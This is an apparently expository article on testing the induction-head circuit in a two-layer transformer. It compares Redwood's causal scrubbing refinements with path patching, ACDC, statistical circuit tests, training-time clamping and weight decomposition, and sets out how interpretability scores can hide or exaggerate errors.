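The attention pattern on a short blog post gave some clues. In "I've", the tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe into two tokens, and from "ve" the head skips both and attends to "I". At full stops it often attends to the current token more than usual. The researchers classed a position as atypical if any of these conditions holds:

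- The previous token is part of a curly apostrophe or quotation mark.
- The previous token is "a" or "an".
- The current token is a full stop or "to".

All other positions are typical. Under refinement 5, the only thing about head 0.0's attention that matters for the keys is whether the position is typical. The experimenter may take the attention weights at a position from another text only if the same position in that text has the same class. This is the only induction experiment in which the two inputs must share a feature, as in the toy model with numbers above 3.

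The joint score rose from 86% to 89%, and the scores for queries and values stayed at 97%. Redwood's write-up gives two figures for the keys, 94% in the list of results and 97% in the text below it. The correct figure is probably 94%, because the text describes a three-point improvement ("94 -> 97%") and the keys had scored 91% in refinement 4.

Redwood calls the rule "clearly somewhat wrong". It groups different kinds of behaviour together. After "a", the head tends to attend two positions back, while at a full stop it gives extra weight to the current token. The rule allows a swap between the two, although the attention weights from one would be wrong for the other. It also misses other contexts in which the head deviates. The researchers said they could easily have improved the rule but kept it simple. Even so, it recovered half of the six-point gap between the keys in refinements 3 and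 4.

Refinement 5 is between refinements 3 and 4 in specificity. It permits fewer swaps than refinement 4, because the classes must match, but far more than refinement 3, which does not alter head 0.0. Its joint score is also between theirs.

### The six hypotheses side by side

The table gives the loss recovered in each test. The last column multiplies the three separate scores.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Product |
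|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| 1. All layer 0 heads, usual attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
| 2. Last three tokens in queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
| 3. Heads 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| 4. Self-attending heads copy the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| 5. Previous-token head typical or atypical | 97% | 94% (also given as 97%) | 97% | 89% | 88% (or 91%) |

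Redwood Research's publications present different refinements as their main result. The post that introduces causal scrubbing reports 86%, from refinement 4. The detailed write-up of the induction experiments gives 89% in its introduction, from refinement 5, which it presents as a bonus after its conclusion. Neither uses the 91% from refinement 3 as its main result.

The order of the refinements also affects how much each appears to add. Allowing the last three tokens raised the query score from 76% to 87%, but the test then still garbled the self-attending heads' copies of the current token. Redwood did not report a test that repairs those copies while limiting the other heads to the current token. If such a test scored well above 86%, longer matching would add less than 11 points to the corrected queries.

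In every row, including the textbook hypothesis, the joint score is close to the product of the three separate scores. For refinement 1, the product is $0.76 \times 0.86 \times 0.97 \approx 0.63$, and the joint score is 62%. If the score for the keys in refinement 5 is 94%, the largest difference in the table is about 1.4 points. If it is 97%, the product for that row is 91%, more than two points above the joint score, which is another small reason to prefer 94%.

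The six rows support multiplying the scores less strongly than they appear to. When all three separate scores are high, subtracting the losses from 100% gives almost the same answer as multiplying the scores. For refinement 3, subtraction gives $100 - 2 - 3 - 3 = 92\%$, the same as the product. The two methods differ by more than two points only for the textbook hypothesis, where subtraction predicts 20%, and for refinement 1, where it predicts 59%. Multiplication is more accurate in both cases. The rows also share many of their separate scores, such as the value score, which is the same in all five refinements. The pattern was observed for six hypotheses in one model, and nothing in causal scrubbing requires it to hold for others.

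## Other tests of the same circuit

Causal scrubbing measures damage by the change in average loss. In April 2023, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the textbook account using path patching and a stricter measure, apparently on the same model and the same three heads. The account scored 28.2%, somewhat below the 35% it scored under causal scrubbing.

### Counting errors in both directions

The test used the first 300 tokens of 100,000 OpenWebText texts and included every token, not only those on a whitelist. For every path through the induction heads that the hypothesis leaves out, the test used a second text as input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a song lyric in which "so" is followed by "bad" and then appears again. The textbook account keeps 15 paths in this example: one from the second "so" to the query, one from "bad" to the value, and 13 to the key. There are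 13 paths to the key because this version lets the previous-token head pass on any token up to and including "bad".

The score compares losses token by token:

$$\left(1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{intact}}|}{\mathbb{E}\,|L_{\text{resampled}} - L_{\text{intact}}|}\right) \times 100\%$$

Here $L_{\text{resampled}}$ is the loss when both induction heads run entirely on the second text. Suppose a swap raises the loss by 0.5 on one token and lowers it by 0.4 on another. The average loss rises by only 0.05, but the average absolute change is 0.45. A hypothesis therefore reaches 100% only if it reproduces the model's loss on every token, including those where the induction heads increase the loss.

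Despite this difference, the two methods rank the three claims in the same order, with the claim about values doing best and the claim about queries worst. The poor result for the queries is therefore unlikely to come from Redwood's choice of tokens or its use of averages.

Unlike in the causal scrubbing results, the product of the separate scores here is not close to the joint score. The scores for values, queries and keys multiply to about 17%, well below the joint score of 28.2%. After the first refinement, the product is 35% and the joint score is 48.6%. One likely reason is that different swaps push the loss on a given token in different directions, so their effects partly offset each other when combined. The close agreement in the causal scrubbing results may therefore depend on the measure as well as the model.

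Part of the shortfall probably comes from head 1.5's parroting. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their three-token version of the account on tokens that had already occurred in the text, excluding the 200 most common ones. That version left 54% of the effect unexplained, more than twice the share on the whitelisted tokens. The head also attended repeatedly to names such as "Brazil" and "UFC" whatever the current token was, which no improved description of the matching could capture.

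The paper gives 0.702 as the average effect of resampling both heads on all tokens, but its table breaking down the effect by kind of token gives 0.432, and the difference is unexplained. The table may cover only head 1.5, which is the subject of the surrounding text, so its percentages are best compared only with each other.

### Searching for the circuit automatically

Causal scrubbing and path patching require a researcher to propose the hypothesis. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that searches for one. ACDC starts with every connection in the model and removes those the model doesn't need.

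The test used Redwood's two-layer model, which has 305 connections when each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately. Of these, 192 run from the eight layer 0 heads to the inputs of the eight layer 1 heads, including 48 to the induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6. The textbook hypothesis keeps two of those 48, which run from head 0.0 to the key input of each induction head.

ACDC works backwards from the output. At each connection it replaces the activation with one from another input, or with zero, and compares the resulting predictions with those of the intact model. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If $G$ is the intact model and $H$ is what remains of it so far, the algorithm deletes a connection for good when

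$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{without the connection}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ limits how much damage a single deletion may do. An appendix to the paper describes the procedure as a series of small causal scrubbing tests. These tests treat each path as either mattering or not, and all the replacement activations come from the same second input, as in Redwood's induction experiments.

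Conmy and colleagues used 40 sequences of 300 tokens from OpenWebText. They measured the divergence only at the second B in patterns of the form AB … AB, where the repetition continues. Redwood also included cases where the repetition breaks off. A connection that matters only in those cases would not appear in the ACDC result.

With $\tau = 0.5623$, the search returned a small circuit containing heads 0.0, 1.5 and 1.6, the same heads that Redwood had picked by eye, whether it replaced activations with those from other inputs or with zeros. This supports the choice of heads, but it is weak evidence that they form the whole mechanism, because the threshold is high. If the divergence is in nats, as is usual, a deletion can change the probability of a typical token by a factor of about 1.75 and still count as harmless. Lower thresholds keep more connections, and the method doesn't determine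 which threshold is correct.

ACDC can also miss a component that has a substitute. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. ACDC deletes the connection from the first head it tests because the other head makes up for it, then keeps the connection from the second because no substitute remains. The resulting circuit includes only one of the gate's two inputs.

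In a model with several interchangeable previous-token heads, ACDC could therefore report only one. But in the induction experiments, ACDC tested the layer 0 heads in increasing order, so at each input it tested the connection from head 0.0 while those from the other seven heads were still in place. At least one connection from head 0.0 survived, which suggests that the other heads could not fully replace it there. However, Conmy and colleagues report that they needed this order to get their better results, and a reliable search should not depend on how the heads are numbered.

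A control experiment scrambled the network's weights and tested whether each search method could make the scrambled version imitate the trained one. A method that can do this finds circuits where none exist. All the methods did much better on the trained network. Two rival methods, which rank or mask whole components, also made some progress on the scrambled one, at least when they replaced activations with zeros.

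### Three statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, took the circuit that ACDC had found in this model with zero ablation and asked whether it has the properties of an ideal circuit. They used the same 40 sequences and scored each prediction by the log probability of the correct token. Their three main tests gave different verdicts:

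- **Equivalence** requires the circuit and the full model to beat each other about equally often, between 40% and 60% of the time. The circuit did better than the model on only 3% of inputs, so it failed.
- **Independence** requires that, once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains has no statistical relation to the performance of the full model. The test found no evidence of a relation ($p = 0.669$), so the circuit passed.
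- **Minimality** requires every connection in the circuit to matter more than connections added at random. The circuit passed this test too.

The failed equivalence test, like the causal scrubbing results, indicates that a small induction circuit does not do everything the model does. It doesn't show how large the shortfall is, because the test measures how often the circuit and the model outperform each other, not by how much. A circuit that was slightly worse on every input would fail as clearly as one that was much worse, even if it recovered 99% of the loss.

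The independence result is compatible with an incomplete circuit if the missing paths can assist the main route but cannot replace it. The rest of the model would then have no relation to the task without the circuit, even though it helps when the circuit is present. Longer matches and extra copies of the current token, which Redwood's refinements added, plausibly work this way. They sharpen the induction head's attention, but they are of little use if information about the previous token never reaches the key.

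Both passes deserve some caution. The circuit passes the independence test when the test detects no relation, and a test with few data can easily miss one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often this happens. The minimality test looks for unimportant connections, but ACDC had already deleted the connections that made little difference on these same sequences, which made the circuit more likely to pass.

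Shi and colleagues also compared the circuit with random ones. It reproduced the model's behavior better than random circuits containing 30% of the model's connections, and removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. They examined four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers, and the induction circuit came closest to the ideal. The other three failed the equivalence and independence tests, and two of them also failed the minimality test.

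### Several previous-token heads in one model

In the textbook hypothesis, the induction head's keys come from one previous-token head. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* tests this kind of claim in a different two-layer attention-only transformer, with eight heads per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Each training sequence has two images, each followed by a label, and then repeats one of the images. The model has to give the label that followed that image earlier. Labels change from sequence to sequence, so the model can't memorise them and has to use induction.

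The model's three previous-token heads are redundant, and so are its induction heads. The trained model answered 99.99% of the sequences correctly. Its accuracy was still about 98% when the researchers removed either the strongest induction head or all the others.

Because of this redundancy, "the keys come from one previous-token head" could mean either that one head is enough to keep the mechanism running or that the model uses only that head rather than all three. Ablating the other two heads supports the first reading. Causal scrubbing tests the second, because it makes the other two heads supply the previous token from the partner sequence, which gives the induction head conflicting information. These conflicts may partly explain why refinement 1 raised Redwood's key score.

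The researchers also intervened during training with a method they call clamping, which holds a chosen computation at an ideal value while the rest of the network trains. Forcing one layer 0 head to attend only to the previous token changed learning little, but forcing all eight to do so slowed it severely. They suspect that some of these heads normally help the induction heads copy labels, and can't do so when forced to attend to the previous token.

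A more extensive clamp came close to building the textbook hypothesis into the network. The researchers gave the induction head queries based on the current token, keys based on the previous token and values based on the attended token, with no other contributions from layer 0. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the input for the queries and keys was A A 0 B A, and the input for the values was the original sequence. The network still had to learn how to match and copy, but the sudden fall in loss took about 75,000 iterations, compared with 200,000 without the clamp.

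The textbook circuit is therefore a workable solution to this task, and a network can learn the remaining steps if someone supplies its inputs. The network that trained freely nevertheless ended up with something more complicated. (The clamp made the task slightly easier, because it kept the two kinds of information apart, whereas they normally share the residual stream.)

The difference from Redwood's model is clearest in the values. When the researchers left the induction heads' attention unchanged and removed the layer 0 outputs from everything else, accuracy fell to 55%, barely better than guessing between the two labels in the sequence. Removing layer 0's direct effect on the output had lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points, so nearly all of the drop came through the values. In Redwood's model, testing the claim that values come only from the embedding recovered 90%.

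The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because the layer 0 outputs may consist partly of transformed copies of the attended token, as in Redwood's model. The 55% therefore shows that the copying depends on layer 0 outputs, but not that these outputs carry information about other tokens.

These experiments break the formation of an induction head into three parts that develop together: looking back one token, matching the query to the key, and copying. Copying had received less attention than the other two because researchers often assumed it was easy to learn. With more possible labels, the network learned to match as quickly as before but took much longer to learn to copy.

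### Taking the weights apart

A newer approach decomposes a model's weights instead of replacing its activations. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied it to an attention-only transformer with two layers and one head per layer. The input is a sequence of random tokens in which a marker token appears twice, once somewhere in the middle and once at the end. The model must predict the token that followed the first marker.

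Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each the product of two vectors:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^T$$

Training pushes the decomposition to use as few pieces as possible on each input. The other pieces must be unnecessary for that input, so the method scales them down by random amounts and checks that the model's output stays the same.

In the toy model, one piece was enough for each of the query, key and value matrices in layer 0, and for the query and key matrices in layer 1. The pieces were mostly active where they should be under the textbook account, in which the token after the first marker attends back to the marker, and the final marker then attends to that token. The value matrix in layer 1 needed 11 pieces, with about five active at a time. Christensen and Smith explain that this matrix has to carry the identity of one token out of 128, which a single direction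 cannot do reliably.

The same reasoning limits what we can conclude about induction from the result. With one piece each for queries and keys, an attention score is the product of one number from the current position and one from the earlier position. Such a head can learn to look for the token after a special marker, but it cannot check whether two arbitrary tokens are the same, which is what an induction head does with "urs". The model also has only one head in layer 0, so it could not have spread the previous-token step over several heads. The decomposition therefore recovers the two-step circuit in a model that had little capacity to implement anything else.

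Christensen and Smith tested what one of the paths carries. In layer 0, the key matrix aligns each token with the position vector of the next position, so a token can find its predecessor by position. When they removed position vectors from the query of the token after the marker, its attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

Decompositions of larger models suggest that a head may not be the natural unit of analysis. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a language model's attention weights into pieces that usually span several heads, with previous-token behaviour as one of its main examples. If the same is true of Redwood's model, head 0.0 is only the largest contributor to a previous-token computation that several heads share.

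*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) examines a single previous-token head in a deeper model. When "went" follows "John", the attention from "went" to "John" depends partly on pieces that respond to names and to words that come after names. Removing these pieces, together with a few that are active almost everywhere, suppresses this attention. Redwood's early tests took the previous-token head's attention weights from an unrelated text, so they would poorly suit a head like this one, whose attention depends on the words involved.

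### What each method can reject

An account of a circuit can leave out a path that matters, include one that does not, or be wrong about what information a path carries. The methods differ in which of these errors they can detect.

| Method | Missing path | Superfluous path | Wrong content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing, as used on induction heads | yes, unless other paths make up for it | only by testing a narrower hypothesis | only where the hypothesis limits the content |
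| Path patching | yes, unless other paths make up for it | only by testing a narrower hypothesis | only by separating the input tokens |
| ACDC | no, it can delete one of two substitutes | yes, down to the threshold | no |
| Tests of equivalence, independence and minimality | yes, through the first two | yes, through minimality | no |
| Clamping during training | no | no | partly, by supplying ideal content |
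| Parameter decomposition | yes, if the output changes | yes, through the pressure to use few pieces | only with further experiments |

Redundancy limits nearly all of these tests. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a model that decides by majority vote among identical components. A hypothesis that includes any majority of them scores perfectly, since the others can never change the outcome. If three previous-token heads voted this way, a hypothesis that included only two of them would pass path patching, and the test would not reveal the third.

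An unnecessary path in a hypothesis does not lower its score in causal scrubbing or path patching, because the path only leaves more of the original text in place. Redwood could detect such paths only by comparing hypotheses, as it did with refinements 3 and 4. ACDC and the minimality test look for them directly.

The hardest error to catch is a mistake about what information a connection carries. ACDC would return the same circuit whether head 0.0 passed on the previous token or the one before it, as long as the connection mattered. Redwood's key test can distinguish these cases because it keeps only the previous token from the original text, but it would not detect whether the induction head used that information for something other than matching. Clamping instead supplies the information that the account specifies and tests whether the network can learn to use it. A network that can may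 still do something different when trained without clamping, as the image-and-label model did.

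## What high and low scores can hide

In the appendix to its method post, Redwood Research guesses that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation of a neural network. It gives up its earlier hope that causal scrubbing could work like proof-checking software, which accepts a mathematical argument only if every step holds. A nearly correct hypothesis can also score badly because the swaps disturb the model more than the hypothesis's small omissions would justify.

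### A false hypothesis that outscores the model

The appendix illustrates false acceptance with a guessing game. Each round consists of a number and a mode, easy or hard, which are equally frequent. The task is to give the last bit of the number's hash, the output of a fixed scrambling procedure that the model cannot carry out. The model can answer 0, 1 or "I don't know", with these rewards:

| Mode | Correct | Incorrect | "I don't know" |
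|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | −20 | 0 |

A guess is right half the time, so it scores 0.5 on average in easy mode and −5 in hard mode. The model's best policy is to guess in easy rounds and say "I don't know" in hard ones, which gives an average score of 0.25 per round.

Under one false hypothesis, the model outputs its guess in easy mode and the correct bit in hard mode. This hypothesis treats the whole model as one node, so causal scrubbing replaces each input with a random one that has the same output under the hypothesis. For a hard round whose correct bit is 1, the possible replacements are other hard rounds whose correct bit is 1 and easy rounds in which the model guesses 1. If the model guesses 0 and 1 equally often, these two groups are the same size. A replacement from the hard group makes the model output "I don't know", which earns 0, while one from the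 easy group makes it output 1, which is correct for the original round and earns 10.

Hard rounds therefore average 5. Easy rounds get worse, because half of their replacements are hard rounds on which the model declines to answer, and their average falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Overall, the scrubbed model earns

$$\frac{5 + 0.25}{2} = 2.625$$

This score is more than ten times the real model's, although the model does not compute hashes. The experimenter has to compute the correct bit to choose the replacement input, and that choice passes the answer to the output.

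A researcher who compared 2.6 with 0.25 would see that something was wrong. But if the hypothesis also left out something the model needs, the resulting damage could bring the average back down towards 0.25, and the hypothesis would look like a good explanation despite its two errors.

This problem mostly does not affect the induction scores. The answer can leak in only through swaps between inputs that share a value under the interpretation. The textbook hypothesis and the first four refinements use no such swaps. Refinement 5 does, but it groups positions by the current and previous tokens, which the model also receives as input.

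### Tests on programs with known answers

In 2023 a group of researchers used Redwood's code to test causal scrubbing on small programs they had written themselves, so that they knew the correct explanation in advance. One program added four digits in a fixed order:

$$((x_0 + x_1) + x_2) + x_3$$

The researchers tested 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. The correct order gave a mean squared error of 0, and shuffling the correct answers gave 68.2. Swapping the first two digits did not raise the error, because their sum is the same either way. Other changes did, and the error was higher when a hypothesis got more steps wrong.

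For example, the program's first step gives 13 for the digits 4, 9, 6 and 1. Under a hypothesis that this step adds the last two digits, it should give 7, so the experimenter may replace the 13 with the step's output on any input whose last two digits add up to 7. One such input is 0, 2, 3 and 4, for which the first step gives 2. With that replacement, the program would return 9 instead of 20, even if the later steps kept their original digits.

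The researchers then built cases in which a false hypothesis scored perfectly. In one, the input consists of three digits and a final element that is either 1 or −1. The correct answer is the sum of all four, but the program adds 2 to it by mistake, so it is always wrong by 2. The false hypothesis is that the final element doesn't matter. If $r$ is the true final element and $r'$ its replacement, the absolute error after scrubbing is $|2 + r' - r|$:

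| True element | Replacement | Share of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 |

The average is still 2, compared with 6 for shuffled answers, so the hypothesis recovers 100%. The researchers called this cancellation, because gains on some inputs exactly offset losses on others.

A simpler case uses two bits, and the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The program returns the first bit, and the false hypothesis is that only the second bit matters. The average error is 0.5 before and after scrubbing. But the program does no better than random guessing, which also gives 0.5, so there is no performance to explain and the formula for loss recovered would divide by zero. The program with the faulty sum is a more serious warning because it does much better than chance.

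Cancellation can occur only if the model makes mistakes, since scrubbing cannot improve perfect predictions. Redwood's two-layer model makes many mistakes on web text, so its induction scores could reflect some cancellation. The shape of the loss function gives partial protection against this. Under squared error, which penalizes large errors disproportionately, scrubbing would have raised the loss of the program with the faulty sum from 4 to 6.

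The next-token loss has a similar property. If a swap turns a steady probability of 0.5 for the correct token into 0.25 half the time and 0.75 the other half, the average loss rises from 0.69 to 0.84. But if the swap lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.25 on one token and raises it from 0.25 to 0.5 on another, the average loss stays exactly the same, so neither change shows up in it.

### Omissions that the score rewards or overlooks

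Scrubbing can also make a model less noisy. A neuron often represents several unrelated features, a property called polysemanticity, and these features interfere with one another. Suppose the interference reaches the output through two terms, $a$ and $b$. The variance of their sum is

$$\text{Var}(a + b) = \text{Var}(a) + \text{Var}(b) + 2\,\text{Cov}(a, b)$$

If the hypothesis treats both terms as unimportant and the experimenter draws them from different inputs, their covariance disappears. For two identical terms with a variance of 1, the variance of the sum falls from 4 to 2. The scrubbed model then has less interference than the real one, and this gain can hide the fact that the hypothesis omits something useful. Redwood Research reports that this happened in one of its experiments on the parenthesis checker.

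Leaving out an inhibitory component can hide an omission in the same way, because the heuristic the component restrains then looks more useful than it is. Redwood reduced this risk in the induction experiments by keeping the examples where a repetition breaks off.

Other errors leave the score unchanged. Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset. In the toy model with three numbers, if the first number were always 2, 5 or 7, "greater than 3" and "odd" would divide the inputs in the same way, so both descriptions would permit the same swaps. The problem hardly arises for induction, where the hypotheses specify tokens and heads rather than features.

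A description can also be too coarse to identify an algorithm. The researchers who tested the 24 orders wrote a program that takes two numbers from 1 to 9 and checks whether

$$\frac{1}{x_0} < \frac{1}{x_1}$$

A hypothesis that represents the whole program as the single node "$x_0 > x_1$" scores perfectly, although the program never compares the two numbers directly. The program's condition and the hypothesis's always agree on the test data, but they disagree for −1 and 2, since $-1 < 0.5$ is true and $-1 > 2$ is false. Someone who took the hypothesis as a description of the program's steps would therefore predict the wrong output for those inputs.

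A Redwood researcher replied that causal scrubbing can distinguish algorithms when the hypothesis specifies their steps. If a hypothesis divides a sorting program into the steps of one algorithm and the program uses another, scrubbing those steps will damage the program's performance. A hypothesis with one node doesn't specify the steps inside that node. The critics agreed, but said that researchers easily forget this when one algorithm seems obvious. Token matching is the obvious algorithm for an induction head, and most of Redwood's scores concern only the information that reaches the head.

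### Nearly right hypotheses with low scores

A simple linear case shows how much damage the false information from resampling can add. Suppose a model's output is the sum of an important term $s$ and a minor, independent term $t$, and a hypothesis includes only $s$. If the experimenter replaces $t$ with its mean, the squared error is $\text{Var}(t)$. If the experimenter replaces it with its value $t'$ on another input, the error is twice as large:

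$$\mathbb{E}\big[(t - t')^2\big] = 2\,\text{Var}(t)$$

This doubling does not necessarily lower a percentage score. On the scale Redwood used for induction, the zero point also comes from resampling, so in the linear case both losses double and the percentage is the same as it would be with means instead of resampling.

Attention is not linear, however. Suppose an induction head can attend to only two positions, "ley" with an attention score of 3 and another with a score of 0. The softmax gives "ley" 95% of the attention. If swapping part of the query adds 3 to the other position's score, the attention divides equally. Setting that part to a neutral value instead would have done no harm. A minor omission can therefore greatly lower the score of an otherwise accurate hypothesis.

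The clearest example in the induction experiments is the copies of the current token that self-attending heads supply. The swaps introduced wrong copies, which partly explains the low query scores in the textbook test and in refinement 2.

Swaps can also combine activations that never occur together. No real text produces a query made from the embedding of "urs" and a transformed copy of " Barcelona", so training has not shaped how the head responds to it. A reader of Redwood Research's post suggested adding tests in which an intervention should change the model's behaviour. A Redwood researcher replied that such tests might push the model so far from its normal activations that even a correct hypothesis would fail.

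Ordinary scrubbing carries some of the same risk, which grows as the hypothesis permits more swaps. The risk was greater for the parenthesis checker than for induction. Replacements in the parenthesis checker often passed through several layers, while in the induction tests the experimenter mixed the two texts only at the inputs to heads in the final layer.

A hypothesis about a continuous feature passes without a serious test if the values must match exactly, because hardly any swaps are then allowed. If a researcher instead groups similar values, the hypothesis implies that differences within a group don't matter, and its score falls if they matter even slightly.

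Refinement 5 has this weakness, because its two classes of position ignore the continuous variation in the previous-token head's attention weights.

Redwood experimented with a generalised version of causal scrubbing in which a hypothesis assigns each swap a probability, so that inputs with similar values could be swapped more often than inputs with very different ones. Because these probabilities can be adjusted gradually, a computer can search for good hypotheses by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. But Redwood had not settled how to combine two such hypotheses.

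One reader of the original post worried that causal scrubbing is too strict a test of whether something counts as a circuit. A few months later, one of Redwood's researchers wrote that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the numbers. He no longer knew whether a low score meant that an explanation was basically wrong or that it was mostly right but missing minor factors.

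### What one partner sequence changes

In the induction experiments, all the swapped activations for an example come from one partner sequence. This raises the scores in some ways and lowers them in others.

With one partner, all the swapped parts come from the same real text, so they keep their usual correlations with one another. This limits the artificial reduction in noise described above. Only the correlations between swapped and unswapped parts disappear.

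In the joint test of the textbook hypothesis, false information from a single partner text is consistent with itself, so it can make the head attend based on repeats in that text. For example, if the partner text contains "Suarez scored" at positions 20 and 21 and "Suarez" again at position 60, the head may attend from position 60 to position 21.

If the queries and keys used different partners, their tokens would seldom match in this way. Independent partners could therefore raise the score, even though they make the hypothesis more specific. They could also lower it by creating more unnatural mixtures. Redwood reports no scores with independent partners, so we don't know whether the score would rise or fall, or by how much.

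Using the same partner in every experiment has a statistical purpose, as *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* explains. If $A$ and $B$ are the losses in two experiments, then

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

When two tests use the same partners, an unusually disruptive partner tends to raise both losses, so the difference between them is less noisy. Comparisons such as 86% against 91% are therefore more reliable than they would be with fresh partners for each test. The individual percentages benefit less, because an unlucky set of partners could shift all of them together. Redwood gives the percentages without error bars, so it is hard to interpret differences of one or two points.

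### Average loss or individual predictions

Comparing predictions input by input would have exposed the cancellation in the program with the faulty sum. The error changes by 2 on half of the inputs, so the average absolute change is 1, even though the average error stays the same. Some critics concluded that causal scrubbing should compare the scrubbed model's outputs with the intact model's, rather than their average losses.

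A hypothesis can recover 100% of the loss even when the scrubbed network computes a different function from the original. A reader of Redwood Research's appendix argued this using a network that has learned $\sin(x)$. Suppose a researcher tests it on data whose correct answer is always 0, and the scrubbed network computes $\cos(x)$. Over a full cycle, both networks have an average squared loss of one half, so the hypothesis recovers 100%. But at $x = 0$, the original network outputs 0 and the scrubbed one outputs 1.

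The reply was that the measure determines what the experiment explains. To learn why the network computes $\sin(x)$, a researcher should measure its distance from $\sin(x)$. If the researcher instead measures the loss on the data with zeros, the experiment explains why the network does as badly as it does, and $\cos(x)$ does equally badly. The reader objected that nobody knows a real network's function in advance, whereas anyone can compare its outputs before and after scrubbing.

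Matching outputs do not guarantee a complete explanation either. The same exchange considers a network with three components that together compute

$$f(x) = \sin(x) + \sin(x) - \sin(x)$$

A hypothesis that includes only one of the positive components can reproduce every output, because the other two components still cancel exactly if both take their values from the same random input. The hypothesis then passes both kinds of comparison but leaves out two active parts of the network, one of which inhibits the other.

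The main argument for average loss is that it is robust to noise. When features interfere, a hypothesis can describe the useful computation correctly and leave the interference as unexplained error. Scrubbing moves that error from one input to another, which keeps the average loss roughly the same but changes individual outputs, so the hypothesis would fail a comparison of outputs. Defenders of the average add that they want to know why a model performs well to predict whether it will do so on new data, and that random interference does not help with this prediction.

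Critics replied that what looks like noise on one dataset may be important on another. A rule that often fires without improving the average might be essential for unfamiliar inputs, and leftover memorised behaviour might be harmless on the test data but seriously harmful elsewhere. An explanation that dismissed both as noise would give wrong predictions about new data, even though its defenders wanted it for making such predictions. One participant in the debate said the choice to dismiss such behaviour as noise was controversial even among the researchers who developed causal scrubbing.

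The textbook hypothesis is about what two heads read, so the case for comparing individual predictions is stronger here. If scrubbing changes where those heads attend and what they predict, the hypothesis is wrong about them, even if the gains and losses balance. The argument from noise is stronger when a researcher only wants to explain why the average loss is low.

Both measures are easy to compute from the same runs. According to the researchers who found the cancellation examples, Redwood later began looking at losses on individual examples too. Path patching compares losses token by token and gives the textbook account a score of 28.2%. Comparing this score with the 35% does not reveal how much cancellation affected the latter, because the two tests also used different tokens.

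### An adversary who adds detail

In each of Redwood's examples of false acceptance, the hypothesis ignores a correlation that would lower the score if scrubbing preserved it. The proposed fix is to let an adversary add details to the hypothesis. If an addition changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important. This fix draws largely on ideas from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), another AI safety organisation.

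The join of two hypotheses $h_1$ and $h_2$ combines them into one hypothesis that permits a swap only if both permit it. Equivalently, each node of the combined interpretation holds a pair of values, one from each hypothesis, and a replacement input must match both.

In the guessing game, the adversary could add the claim that the mode matters. The experimenter would then have to replace hard rounds with hard rounds and easy rounds with easy rounds. The model always says "I don't know" on hard rounds. The average reward would fall from 2.625 to 0.25, exposing the false hypothesis.

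The same method works for the program that returns the first of two bits. The false hypothesis is that only the second bit matters, and its average error is 0.5. An adversary can add the claim that the first bit matters when the second is 0. Scrubbing then preserves the first bit on those inputs, so the output there is always correct and the average error falls to 0.25.

It does not work for the program with the faulty sum. The average error remains exactly 2 however finely the adversary divides the inputs. The error is always $2 + r' - r$, and causal scrubbing gives the replacements $r'$ the same overall distribution as the true elements $r$, so their differences average to zero. A join can therefore detect some kinds of cancellation but not all.

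A harsher adversary could choose the swaps itself. The false hypothesis allows any replacement for the final element, so this adversary could always use 1. The error would be 2 when the true element is 1 and 4 when it is −1, for an average of 3. In the discussion of these examples, one participant pointed out that choosing the worst swap is a different test from adding a hypothesis. Another suspected that looking only at the worst case would give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

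Redwood's proposal remained unfinished because two graphs can be joined only if they are compatible. The adversary needs the same freedom to rewrite the model that researchers have, but if its version divides the computation differently from the original, there may be no way to combine them. Redwood said in the appendix, published in December 2022, that ARC had worked on essentially this problem for a while without solving it.

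It also did not settle how to reward specific hypotheses. One idea was to limit how much each hypothesis may reduce the randomness of the swaps, but the process might still produce explanations that no human could understand.

The first three refinements of the induction hypothesis resemble details an adversary might add to change its score. The textbook hypothesis clearly fails this test, because the refinements raised its score from 35% to 91%. Redwood does not report a similar search for details that would change the scores of the later refinements, so those could still leave something out even if they score high.

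### How much depends on the ablation

Researchers who use simpler methods than causal scrubbing must also choose how to remove part of a model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how this choice affects the scores of published circuits. Their main case is a circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the correct next word is "Mary".

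The original study of this circuit measured how strongly the model prefers the correct name to the other one, and reported that the circuit preserves 87% of this preference. It had ablated whole components outside the circuit, setting them to their mean activation at particular token positions. Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time:

- Ablating connections instead of whole components gave substantially higher scores.
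- Resampling gave lower scores than means, although the difference was statistically clear only for whole components.
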